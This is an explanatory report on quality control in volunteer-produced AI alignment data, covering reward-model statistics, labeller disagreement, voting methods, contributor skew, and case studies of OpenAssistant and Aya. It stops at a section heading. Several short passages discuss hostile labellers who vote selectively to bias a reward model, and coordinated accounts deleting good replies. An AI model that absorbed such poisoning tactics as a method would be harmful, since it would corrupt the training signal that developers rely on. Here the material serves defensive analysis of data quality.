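# Quality control for volunteer-produced alignment data

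## What volunteer alignment data is and how bad labels enter it

Alignment data consists of the examples, ratings and rankings that developers use to train or test how an AI model should behave. Most of it comes from paid labellers, and the companies that buy it seldom publish it. Some comes from volunteers working in the open. In the OpenAssistant project, for example, unpaid contributors wrote a chatbot's training conversations and ranked the replies. Anyone can inspect this open data, and in many such projects anyone can add to it, including people who are bored, confused or ill-intentioned. Wikipedia and other volunteer projects have dealt with such people for more than two decades, but usually on questions that a source, a photograph or an expert can settle. There is often no comparable way to settle which of two chatbot answers is better.

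### How a vote becomes behaviour

A demonstration is a complete answer written by a person. The model is trained to reproduce it word by word, including any errors. A rating gives a single answer a number. A ranking puts several answers to the same prompt in order. Many projects ask labellers to compare only two answers at a time because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, pairs are simple and fit standard statistical models of choice. Preference data is made up of such comparisons, and a typical record holds a prompt, the answer a labeller preferred and the answer the labeller rejected.

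A chatbot will write answers that no labeller has compared. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on preferences, developers therefore first build a reward model to stand in for the labellers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes replacing a language model's final output layer with one that produces a single number. Developers then train this model until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones. Next, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards whatever scores well.

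The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers i and j have scores s_i and s_j, the chance that a labeller prefers i is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Suppose one answer scores 2 and the other 1. The gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 labellers in 100 should choose the higher-scoring answer. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because votes carry information only about differences between scores. With a gap of 0, labellers should split evenly, and with a gap of 2, about 88% should choose the higher-scoring answer.

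Training fits the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, so the damage from bad votes is easy to calculate. If 20% of the labellers in the example flip a coin, the stronger answer's share of the vote falls from 73% to 68%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.78. If the same 20% deliberately vote for the weaker answer, the share falls to 58% and the gap to 0.34, so sabotage reduces the gap about three times as much as random voting in this example.

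### Careless, hostile, or of another mind

Carelessness is the familiar source of bad labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a labeller who twice rated a reply that only repeated the user's prompt, giving it 47 out of 100 one time and 1 the other. The reply was useless, so 1 was a fair score, and the 47 suggests that the labeller had not read it that time.

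Hostile contributors want a particular result. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that feedback often comes from ordinary users, so an adversary among them could bias a reward model towards a demographic group, a political entity or an unscientific view. Such a person has good reason to vote sensibly on most pairs and badly only on those relevant to their goal.

Honest disagreement between labellers is very common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets whose publishers had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, where four people compared each of 10,000 pairs, labellers diverged on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people compared each of 12,000 pairs, they diverged on 24%. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one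 cause per pair. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Vague prompts, where the two answers reflected different but defensible interpretations, contributed to about a fifth. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively.

Standard reward models do not capture this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on the two datasets, the models scored the two responses in a contested pair about as far apart as those in a pair on which everyone agreed. A chatbot trained on such scores learns one side's preference as if everyone had shared it.

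People also disagree with themselves. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. Across the dataset, scores for 136 of 683 near-identical pairs differed by at least 15 points. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that in 57% of these the content gave no basis for any preference, and that in another 32% people seemed to have formed their opinions on the spot. These percentages rest on the researchers' own classification of a small number of cases.

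### Why agreement cannot sort them

Projects usually monitor quality through agreement, meaning how often labellers give the same judgement. Since two people guessing at random between two options will match half the time, researchers correct for chance with a kappa statistic:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. MultiPref has a kappa of 0.27 and HelpSteer2 has 0.39. These values would look poor for a task such as spotting a cat in a photograph.

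Carelessness, sabotage and honest differences in taste can all produce the same agreement rate. If labellers split 60 to 40 on every pair of answers, a fifth of them may have read carefully and all chosen the better answer while the rest flipped coins. Alternatively, 60% may have voted sincerely while 40% were saboteurs, or everyone may have been careful and sincere, with 60% preferring short answers. In all three cases, two randomly chosen labellers agree 52% of the time, and kappa is 0.04 if the order of the answers is random. Yet the coin-flippers should be trained or dropped, the saboteurs banned, and both groups of honest readers kept. High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels either, since one person can submit identical votes from twenty fake accounts.

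Separating the causes takes other evidence. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four labellers to judge whether one sentence follows from another in 500 items, and to explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if a labeller no longer accepted any of the explanations for it. Agreement (on a related chance-corrected measure) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once labellers had removed their own mistakes, and to 0.69 when only labels that their colleagues accepted were kept. Real disagreement remained after both steps. The procedure took each labeller around 41 hours, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer.

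Asking the same person the same question twice takes less effort, and reveals when they are careless or have no opinion. It doesn't detect a saboteur who answers consistently, or a labeller who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" where others read it as "comforting".

### What extra votes buy

The oldest defence against bad labels is redundancy, in which several people judge the same item and the majority label is used. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, which rises to 83.7% with five labellers. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) sets out the general proof that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time,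 the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If each is right less than half the time, majority voting lowers accuracy. For example, three labellers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

Extra votes improve accuracy mainly when labellers make independent mistakes. If all the labellers make the same mistakes, the second and third votes are copies of the first and accuracy stays at 70%. More realistically, their mistakes overlap only partly. Suppose labellers are right 85% of the time on four in five items, but only 10% of the time on the rest, where a confident but false answer fools nearly everyone. Their average accuracy is still 70%.

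| Labellers per item | Independent errors | One item in five fools most people | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.7% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.0% | 70% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 80% | 70% |

The 80% ceiling is an instance of a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), which states that as the number of voters grows, the majority goes wrong on exactly those items where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The same paper calculates that with a correlation of 0.1 between votes, the vote share among a thousand people varies about as much as it would among ten independent voters. *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science*, by Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues, reports a similar pattern among volunteers who looked for signs of wetland loss in aerial photographs of Louisiana. Going from three votes to ten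 added about 10 percentage points of accuracy on images of medium difficulty, and almost nothing on the hardest. Some projects, including several on the citizen-science platform Zooniverse, also weight each vote by the labeller's reliability.

These calculations all assume that a volunteer is "right 70% of the time", but a preference may have no right answer. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (Chai, Sun and Zhang, 2024) points out that most quality-control methods assume each task has one true answer. If 60% of people prefer the short answer and 40% the long one, a majority vote among three people will pick the short one 65% of the time, and a vote among five will pick it 68% of the time. Adding voters therefore overrules the minority more reliably, and the combined label estimates the majority taste of the people who took part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*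 (2026) makes the corresponding point about Bradley–Terry training, which it compares to a hidden rule for weighing people's interests against one another. It adds that direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

### When a few people do most of the work

Contributions are rarely even, which makes it more important who took part. Contributor skew is the degree to which a few contributors supply most of a project's data. The simplest measure is the share supplied by the top contributor, the top ten or the top 10%. VOLCROWE (2015), a research project on the economics of volunteering, reported that the top 10% of contributors supplied over 90% of the input to the Zooniverse projects it studied.

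The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, summarises the whole distribution. Line contributors up from least to most active and let L(p) be the share of the data that the bottom fraction p supplied. Then

$$G = 1 - 2\int_0^1 L(p)\,dp$$

A Gini coefficient of zero means that everyone contributed equally, and values near 1 mean that almost everything came from a few people. If nine people supply one label each and a tenth supplies 91, the Gini is 0.81. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) found a Gini of 0.941 among the 6,654 speakers in the Pashto part of Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection of speech recordings. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports 0.679 overall for people who write Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X attach to posts, with the figure falling to about 0.5 from late 2023.

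The Gini measures inequality only among people who took part, so it can mislead in small projects. If two people each write half of a dataset, the Gini is 0, which means perfect equality. A crowd of one-time visitors raises it without giving anyone more influence over the dataset. The Gini is best reported alongside the top shares and the number of contributors.

Redundant votes protect less against bad labels when participation is skewed. If the same three enthusiasts cast all three votes on most items, the habits they share affect labels throughout the dataset, and adding more items will not average them out.

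### How volunteers differ from paid labellers

A company can recruit to a quota, as Meta did for its Community Alignment dataset, which drew on five countries with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). A volunteer project takes whoever signs up, and people sign up for different reasons. *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments* (Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke, 2017) reports a survey of 7,674 volunteers on an online experiment site, which found five motives for taking part: boredom, fun, comparison with others, learning about oneself and helping science. Those who were mainly bored paid less attention and dropped out more often than those who wanted to help science. The mix of motives also varied between experiments, so removing inattentive participants,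 a standard cleaning step, can change which kinds of people the data represent.

Volunteers can label at least as accurately as paid workers. In the Louisiana project, volunteer majorities matched the experts on 89.6% of images, against 70.4% for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Answering "no" every time would have scored 67.1%. The volunteers had cast far more votes per image, but when Gandhi and colleagues cut these to the same number, volunteer accuracy fell only to 86.5%. However, the workers got a flat $1.30 regardless of how many images they labelled, and the comparison was made afterwards, not in a controlled experiment. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues gave paid workers a planet-hunting task that volunteers had already done and found comparable accuracy under a suitable pay scheme. They had also imposed a minimum time per item, a cap on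 marks and a cut-off for inactivity to prevent shirking. These results suggest that the terms of payment matter more than payment itself.

Volunteers can leave if they dislike controls like these. The best evidence on what they will tolerate comes from *Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014), which used advertisements to bring unpaid visitors to online quizzes. Some questions were test items with known answers, and others collected new knowledge. People were more likely to leave after a wrong answer, which helped the project by filtering out weaker players. They were also more likely to leave when they weren't told whether their answer was right. Projects that collect preferences often can't give this feedback, so they lose both the filter and one of the rewards for taking part.

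### The case for open feedback, and what came of it

*The Future of Open Human Feedback* (Don-Yehiya et al., 2024) objects that leading AI companies collect most human feedback and keep it to themselves. Drawing on citizen science, open-source software and peer production such as Wikipedia, it proposes a common pool of feedback supplied by feedback loops. People use a specialised model, their feedback improves it, and the improvement gives them a reason to continue. This is a sensible way to keep contributors coming back. It helps less with quality, because the older projects could usually check a contribution against something, which is harder to do with alignment feedback.

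Several open collections have appeared since. Arena Human Preference 140K pairs users' own prompts with their votes for one of two anonymous models, a tie, or neither (*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, 2026). The French government opened a similar site, compar:IA, in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues report in *compar:IA* (2026) that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and that about 89% of its data is in French. Contributors receive no money, badges or rankings, but they can use 104 models for free. After voting, they learn which two models they compared and roughly how much energy the answers used.

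compar:IA also shows what openness can cost. Visitors need no account and the site keeps only short-term session identifiers, which protects privacy and brings in people who would never register. It also means that nobody can reliably work out how many of those votes came from the same person. Termignon and colleagues call their model rankings indicative, because the prompts, the users and self-selection all shape them.

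Meta's researchers found that the answers on offer also limit what labellers can express. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, and labellers cannot choose an answer that no model wrote. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore prompted a model to produce varied answers and collected 233,319 comparisons.

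*MonitrLLM* (2026), a proposal for community-run evaluation, objects that large collections, including OpenAssistant, treat conversations as interchangeable data points. It also objects that the communities that depend on a system have almost no say in what counts as a good answer or how to collect the judgements.

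## OpenAssistant: volunteers write and rank a chatbot's training data

OpenAssistant was a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes datasets for AI research, collected volunteers' contributions through a website between January and November 2023. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the first public release, OASST1. By then more than 13,500 volunteers had completed over 625,000 tasks, and the release contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers asked the questions, answered them in the role of the chatbot, checked one another's messages and ranked the answers, so the project relied on the same crowd for both its data and its quality control.

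### From one question to a finished tree

The messages form trees. Each tree starts with a prompt and branches wherever people have written more than one reply to the same message, so any path down from the prompt is a conversation. Open Assistant illustrates the format with a tree that starts with "Why can't we divide by 0?" and has two answers to it. Under one answer, a volunteer playing the user complains that maths is confusing and mentions irrational numbers, and a further answer explains them.

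A prompt had to pass a review and be drawn in a lottery before anyone could reply to it. In the review, three other users judged whether the prompt was spam, broke the guidelines or was of poor quality, and the project set an acceptance threshold of 0.6. If reviewers voted yes or no, at least two of the three had to approve, since one approval gives 0.33 and two give 0.67. The project needed the lottery because people liked writing prompts and produced far more than it could use. In OASST1, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees consist of a single prompt still waiting to be drawn, and only 10,968 are complete.

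Volunteers then added messages to accepted prompts, forming conversation trees. The website split this work into small, separate tasks, so if a volunteer left after writing one reply, someone else could continue the tree. Kilcher and colleagues changed the settings during collection, but the ones they list allow two replies per message, with one follow-up question per answer and a target of nine messages per tree. One prompt, two answers, a follow-up to each answer and two answers to each follow-up make nine.

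Most of the work on such a tree is checking. Each of its nine messages got three reviews, and each of its three pairs of competing answers needed three rankings. Volunteers therefore did 27 reviews and nine rankings, a total of 36 checking tasks, for nine writing tasks.

The system abandoned a tree if its prompt failed review and halted it if more than 25 people skipped one of its messages instead of replying. Moderators could also halt a tree manually.

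This much redundancy requires many volunteers in every language. The final release, OASST2, contains 763 Swedish messages, but only one is in a completed tree. Of the 1,635 Korean messages, 24 are. Many of these messages are probably prompts that were never selected in the lottery. In a language with only a handful of active volunteers, it would have been hard to find three reviewers and three rankers for everything else.

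### A rulebook in place of a right answer

OpenAssistant partly made up for the lack of correct answers by defining "better" for its volunteers. In its guidelines, the project asked them to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, ignore their personal beliefs and the length of a reply, and penalise replies that lacked a needed warning. They were to rank a reply that admitted to not knowing the answer below a correct one and above a false one, so ranking a confident falsehood above "I don't know" was a mistake regardless of the volunteer's taste.

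The guidelines still leave much to volunteers' judgment. They call for friendly, concise and complete replies but don't specify how rankers should weigh completeness against brevity. At least one feature of the website also conflicted with the call for concise replies, a progress bar under the text box that encouraged volunteers to write longer ones.

A rulebook also moves some of the power from the labellers to whoever writes the rules. For example, under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to answer a request for an opinion with at least two common viewpoints, without attributing any of them to the assistant. A labeller who preferred a frank opinion was supposed to rank against that preference. Volunteers could propose changes to the rules in the project's GitHub repository, but the rankings mostly estimate how well a reply followed the existing rules.

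Kilcher and colleagues give no agreement statistic for the rankings, so it is hard to tell how consistently people applied these rules. One test would be to have new people judge the same answers. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) had 24 participants in a laboratory choose between pairs of OpenAssistant replies under a shortened version of the original procedure. However, they designed the study to record eye movements, and they selected the two most contrasting replies to each prompt. Agreement on such pairs would be little evidence of agreement on close calls, where labellers are most likely to differ.

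### Points, red flags and the Trollboard

Volunteers earned points for each task, with more for harder ones such as answering as the assistant. The website displayed daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and high scorers rose through levels. To discourage volunteers from rushing, the project deferred a significant portion of the points. Volunteers received these points for a reply only if other users later judged that it was not spam and ranked it highly, and they could lose points if other users marked it as spam or voted it down.

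Deferred points reduce the reward for careless work without requiring anyone to know the right answer, but they reward whatever the other volunteers like. Volunteers still have a reason to produce a lot of acceptable work, because a leaderboard ranks them by total points. This competition may concentrate the work further among a few contributors. In the multilingual project Aya, which also had a leaderboard, one or two people wrote everything in some languages.

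The software deleted a reply if other volunteers gave it more than four red flags, and ended the whole tree if a prompt received that many. Users could also report messages to volunteer moderators, who could delete a single message or everything a user had written. To help moderators find the worst offenders, the website gave them a second leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received.

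Kilcher and colleagues call the Trollboard an effective answer to the shortage of moderators, but they give no figures. Its main merit is that moderators used it only to decide where to look. A volunteer with unpopular views would also have collected down-votes, but a moderator who read the messages could tell that person from a vandal.

Random assignment gave the reviews some protection against organised groups. According to LAION's reviewer instructions, *Classifying an assistant reply*, the website showed each person a random message by somebody else. If 10% of reviewers worked together, they would supply at least two of the three reviews on only 2.8% of messages, rising to 10.4% of messages if 20% of reviewers did so. But volunteers could also choose to label any message they came across. If those voluntary labels counted as red flags, five accounts acting together could have deleted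 a good reply, even if one person controlled all five.

### Merging three rankings into one

OpenAssistant combined the rankings of each set of replies with a voting method called ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. The method has three steps:

1. For every pair of replies, count how many people placed each one above the other.
2. Sort the winning comparisons from strongest to weakest.
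3. Accept them in that order, skipping any that would contradict the ones already accepted.

Kilcher and colleagues illustrate this with three rankers. Two put the replies in the order A, B, C, and the third puts them in the order B, A, C. All three place both A and B above C, so those two comparisons have three votes each and are considered first. A beats B by two votes to one, so that comparison is considered last. The three results don't contradict one another, so the merged order is A, B, C.

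The method is more useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose nine people rank three replies. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no single ranking can agree with all three.

| Comparison | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B above C | 7 | 2 | accepted |
| A above B | 6 | 3 | accepted |
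| C above A | 5 | 4 | skipped, because A is already above B and B above C |

The merged order is again A, B, C, although five of the nine people prefer C to A. Ranked pairs breaks the circle of preferences by overruling the smallest majority.

OpenAssistant required only three rankings, and with three people, ranked pairs cannot find a weakest link in a circle of three replies. Such a circle arises only when the three people rank the replies in orders like ABC, BCA and CAB. Every comparison is then won by two votes to one, so the order depends on the software's tie-breaking rule. With two replies per message, as in the published settings, circles cannot arise, and ranked pairs gives the same result as a majority vote.

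The number of votes and how they are used matter more than the choice of method. To train the reward model, Kilcher and colleagues split the merged order into pairs and counted each pair as a win for the higher-ranked reply. In the three-person example, A's two-to-one victory over B counted the same as its unanimous victory over C. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a two-to-one split corresponds to a score gap of only 0.69, while a unanimous vote sets no upper limit on the gap. Merging before training discards the difference between split and unanimous votes. The released files don't preserve it either, because they give each reply's final rank without the individual rankings.

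Training also revealed a weakness unrelated to bad labels. Reinforcement learning from the reward model improved the chatbots less, and less uniformly, than OpenAI had reported for its own models. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because their volunteers had ranked answers written by people, whereas the reward model had to score answers written by a chatbot.

### What moderation removed

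To test the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, an automatic toxicity detector, on 3,422 deleted messages and 71,359 retained ones. The sample covered English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, and left out unfinished trees because moderators might still have removed messages from them. The deleted messages had higher average scores in all six of Detoxify's categories, including these three:

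| Category | Deleted | Retained | Deleted ÷ retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% | 3.4 |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% | 5.4 |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% | 7.9 |

Kilcher and colleagues conclude that the moderation was effective. The ratios do suggest that volunteers and moderators removed messages for sensible reasons, but they are weak evidence of how much bad material got through. If each score were the probability that a message was obscene, the deleted group would contain about 67 obscene messages and the retained group about 410, because the retained group is 21 times as large. The second figure is probably too high, since Detoxify also gives small scores to harmless text, but the ratio can be large even when moderation misses many obscene messages.

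Moderators also deleted messages for factual errors and bad grammar, which Detoxify doesn't measure, and deleting a message removed every reply beneath it, including good ones. This explains why even the deleted messages have low toxicity scores on average. The Detoxify comparison also can't detect confident factual errors that passed three reviews, which may be more harmful in a chatbot's training data than rude words. A stronger test would have experts read a random sample from each group and count the messages that were wrongly kept or wrongly deleted.

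### Who supplied the data

Kilcher and colleagues report a survey in which 89.1% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26. The survey was posted on Discord, the chat service where the community gathered, and 270 people answered it, about 2% of the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues point out that active contributors were more likely to see the survey and respond. Those contributors also wrote and ranked more of the data, so the survey is more informative about the data than its size suggests.

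Publicity also affected the mix of languages. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to promotion by prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community, and thank one of them, Carlos Santana. Spanish makes up 21% of the messages in OASST2's completed trees, compared with 4.5% for German. Checking individual messages would not correct a gap like this, which comes from unbalanced recruitment.

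A small number of power users contributed a significant share of OASST1. Kilcher and colleagues expect the dataset to over-represent these users' values and interests, but leave the size of the effect to further research. Measuring it would require training models on data with different degrees of skew.

The skew itself should be easier to measure. OASST2 labels each message with a code that identifies its author without giving a name, so anyone with the files could calculate the share of messages written by the most prolific authors and a Gini coefficient, for the whole dataset or for each language. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

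A complete count of authors would still miss the people who rated and ranked the messages. The files give each rating as an average with the number of raters, and don't identify the raters or rankers. If ten volunteers had submitted a third of all the rankings, no one could tell from the release. For preference data, this gap is more serious than an incomplete count of authors, because reward models learn from the rankings. A future project could easily fix it by publishing each judgement with an anonymous code for the labeller, though linking thousands of one person's judgements carries some privacy risk.

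### Answers pasted from ChatGPT

ChatGPT was already popular when the project began, so volunteers could copy a fluent answer from it in seconds. The guidelines forbade this. The project banned people it caught and deleted their contributions. It also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed the messages that contained them. LAION told reviewers to penalise machine-written answers and suggested a detector called ZeroGPT, but warned that such tools can mistake human writing for a chatbot's and can miss text that a chatbot wrote.

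A phrase filter misses people who edit the text they paste, and it can flag people who follow the rules. OpenAssistant told volunteers in its guidelines that, on risky topics such as medicine and law, they should warn the user that the assistant, as a language model, might be wrong. A volunteer who did this but added the word "large" would have written one of the forbidden phrases.

Kilcher and colleagues say that up-votes and down-votes also helped to filter out generic answers that might have come from an AI. That is plausible for bland answers, but voters could have favored good AI-written ones. ChatGPT's answers were polite, well formatted and free of typos, and the guidelines asked rankers to reward all three qualities. Under the deferred points system, a volunteer who pasted such an answer could have earned more points than one who spent half an hour writing their own.

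It is unknown how much pasted text remained in the data. Kilcher and colleagues accept that their measures could not have removed all of it and that users of the data might need to filter it further. In *The Hugging Chat AI Linked me to openai.com*, a user describes asking HuggingChat, which then ran an OpenAssistant model, whether there was anything it could not do. Its reply ended by directing the user to OpenAI's documentation. A member of the HuggingChat team guessed that OpenAssistant's training was the cause. Pasted ChatGPT answers could explain the reply, but so could web pages in the underlying model's original training data. At least one OpenAssistant model was also trained on Vicuna, another dataset, in which language models wrote the replies.

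Machine-written text is much less of a problem when people declare it, because researchers who want only human writing can then remove it. OASST1 includes 8,576 messages that the project itself generated with AI, and OASST2 marks such messages and has a field for the model's name. Researchers cannot filter out AI-written answers that volunteers passed off as their own in this way.

More recent evidence suggests that undeclared AI text has become common. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen AI-written responses, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. The survey counted researchers who noticed the problem, so it doesn't give the share of answers that were machine-written. The paper also cites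 a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a later finding that 34% of participants on the paid research platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in crowdsourced text, and note that detectors do especially badly on passages that a person and a model wrote together. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed AI text, 28 relied on a writing style that looked artificial, 28 on suspiciously fast answers, and only five on automatic detectors. Seventeen of the 44 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers, so some honest people have probably been penalized because their writing seemed too smooth. Nine of the 155 survey respondents said they had used AI to help fill in the survey.

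Most of this evidence concerns paid workers, who earn more per hour if a chatbot does the writing. Volunteers have less to gain, but points and leaderboards still give them some reason to use one, and Wikipedia's volunteers have also had to write rules on AI text. Unusual speed seems to be the most useful warning sign for an open project. A very fast answer doesn't prove that the contributor used a chatbot, but it probably involved little effort either way, as Velutharambath and colleagues point out. A site could hold such answers for closer review without accusing the contributor of anything.

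### Why the project ended and what it left

Willison recounts in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that founder Yannic Kilcher announced in a video on 24 October 2023 that the project was shutting down. The team considered it a success because other groups had trained models on the data, but they could no longer justify the work of running the website and the moderation teams.

Other accounts point to a shortage of people. *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a post on GitHub, complains about the project's leadership and silence. In a reply, someone who appears to be a founder wrote that the whole founding team had jobs, companies or other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to contribute or take over. Another GitHub post says that many contributors had lost interest after doing a great deal of work.

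The two explanations fit together. When four-fifths of the tasks on a tree are checks, a project that loses labellers soon has prompts that nobody reviews and answers that nobody ranks. Prompt writing was popular, but prompts alone couldn't complete a tree, so keeping labellers was part of quality control. In the survey, 62% of respondents called the tasks enjoyable and 41% found them repetitive, though these were people still active enough to answer. More than 95% were glad to have taken part, though they didn't necessarily want to continue.

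OASST2 is a snapshot of everything collected up to 5 November 2023. It contains 208,584 messages in 70,642 trees:

| State of the tree | Number of trees |
|---|---|
| Complete | 13,854 |
| Prompt waiting in the lottery | 44,550 |
| Prompt under review | 4,319 |
| Still growing | 3,102 |
| Halted by a moderator | 3,089 |
| Abandoned as low quality | 1,708 |
| Waiting for rankings | 20 |

The completed trees hold 135,174 messages, and most people who train models need only these. Open Assistant also published a separate file of 19,296 messages that moderators had deleted or reviewers had rejected. Moderators often deleted messages for low quality or for a wrong language tag, which is a clerical mistake and not evidence of the writer's intentions. Publishing the rejects was a good decision because it lets outsiders check the moderators' work and recover messages they think should have been kept.

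Open Assistant describes its main file as free of spam and deleted messages, but by its own statistics the file contains 4,376 deleted messages. Each message has a marker showing whether it was deleted, so users should check the markers before training. Because the project is over, nobody is reviewing the unfinished trees, and one user's corrections will not reach the copies that others have already downloaded.

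### The case for paying people instead

*Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, November 2026) argues that AI companies should buy the alignment data they need, since they already pay professionals to demonstrate how to use PowerPoint. The post proposes paying scholars and moral thinkers from many traditions to write out how they would reason through hard questions, and to play the assistant in long conversations. It recommends fair pay so that people give their best effort, and suggests collecting perhaps two gigabytes of text.

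The proposed two gigabytes would be about twelve times the size of the main OASST2 dataset, which takes up 0.17 gigabytes including all its labels. Two gigabytes of English is roughly 330 million words. If people produced 500 finished words an hour and earned $50 an hour, the writing would cost about $33 million, and checking it would cost more. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a volunteer project could not.

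The best argument for payment in OpenAssistant's record is that volunteers choose the work they enjoy. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a dataset that its makers built with about 200 paid annotators after running into the limits of OpenAssistant's data. That data had little coverage of some tasks, including rewriting, summarising and extracting information. These usually require the labeller to read a long source text, which may have put volunteers off. An employer can assign such work and limit how much of the data any one person supplies.

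Paid projects also have to deal with unreliable labellers. *HelpSteer2* (2024) had about 1,000 paid annotators in the United States rate answers, and their initial agreement was low. The project removed annotators who seemed untrustworthy or consistently disagreed with others, collected up to five ratings per answer, and kept the three that agreed most. Agreement on helpfulness rose to a kappa of 0.706.

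The method itself produces part of this improvement. If five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three will always match, so keeping the three who agree most would give perfect agreement on pure noise. The effect is weaker with ratings on a scale, but it still inflates the agreement statistic. The selection also discards sincere minority judgements along with careless ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later paid collection, applies the same rule to preferences. OpenAssistant's merged rankings hide disagreement in a similar way, so paying annotators doesn't solve this problem.

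Payment does not guarantee care either, as the flat-fee workers in the Louisiana wetlands project showed, and paid crowdworkers can now have a chatbot write for them and have a reason to do so. The proposal to pay thinkers for considered reasoning is most attractive where expertise is scarce and the work is tedious. Whoever paid them would have to choose which scholars and traditions to include, and would need a way to check that the scholars had written the answers themselves.

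## Aya: language communities where one or two people wrote everything

Aya was a project to collect instruction data, meaning prompts paired with suitable answers, in languages that AI developers had mostly neglected. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, ran it in 2023. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and that volunteers produced 204,114 prompt–answer pairs in 65 languages over eight months. English makes up about 2% of the pairs, compared with 42.8% of OpenAssistant's data. The organisers relied on 84 "language ambassadors" to recruit volunteers and watch for problems specific to their language, but some languages still ended up with a single writer.

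### Writing, editing and rating

Volunteers could do three tasks. They could write a prompt and its answer from scratch, or give an existing pair a thumbs up or down and edit it if it fell short. They could also compare an edited pair with the earlier version on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), where 3 meant no noticeable difference. The website passed the output of each task to the next, so in principle a second volunteer edited the first one's work and a third judged the edit. The third volunteer saw the editor's name, which may have discouraged harsh ratings in a language with only a few active volunteers.

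Before release, Singh and colleagues required each language to have at least 50 contributions and each edited pair to differ from the earlier version by an edit distance of at least 5. Edit distance is the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. The edit-distance rule kept out near-duplicates, but it could also exclude important corrections. Changing 1944 to 1954 has a distance of only 1, so the release would keep the wrong date, while adding "Sure, " to the start of an answer has a distance of 6 and would pass.

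Neither rule tests quality. In the languages that qualified, Singh and colleagues released every pair that volunteers wrote from scratch, although reviewers approved only about 81% of those they judged. When someone rewrote a poor pair, both versions normally went into the dataset. The dataset contains 138,844 pairs written from scratch, 43,641 edits of such pairs, and 21,629 edits of material from other datasets, some of it machine-translated.

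### How few people wrote each language

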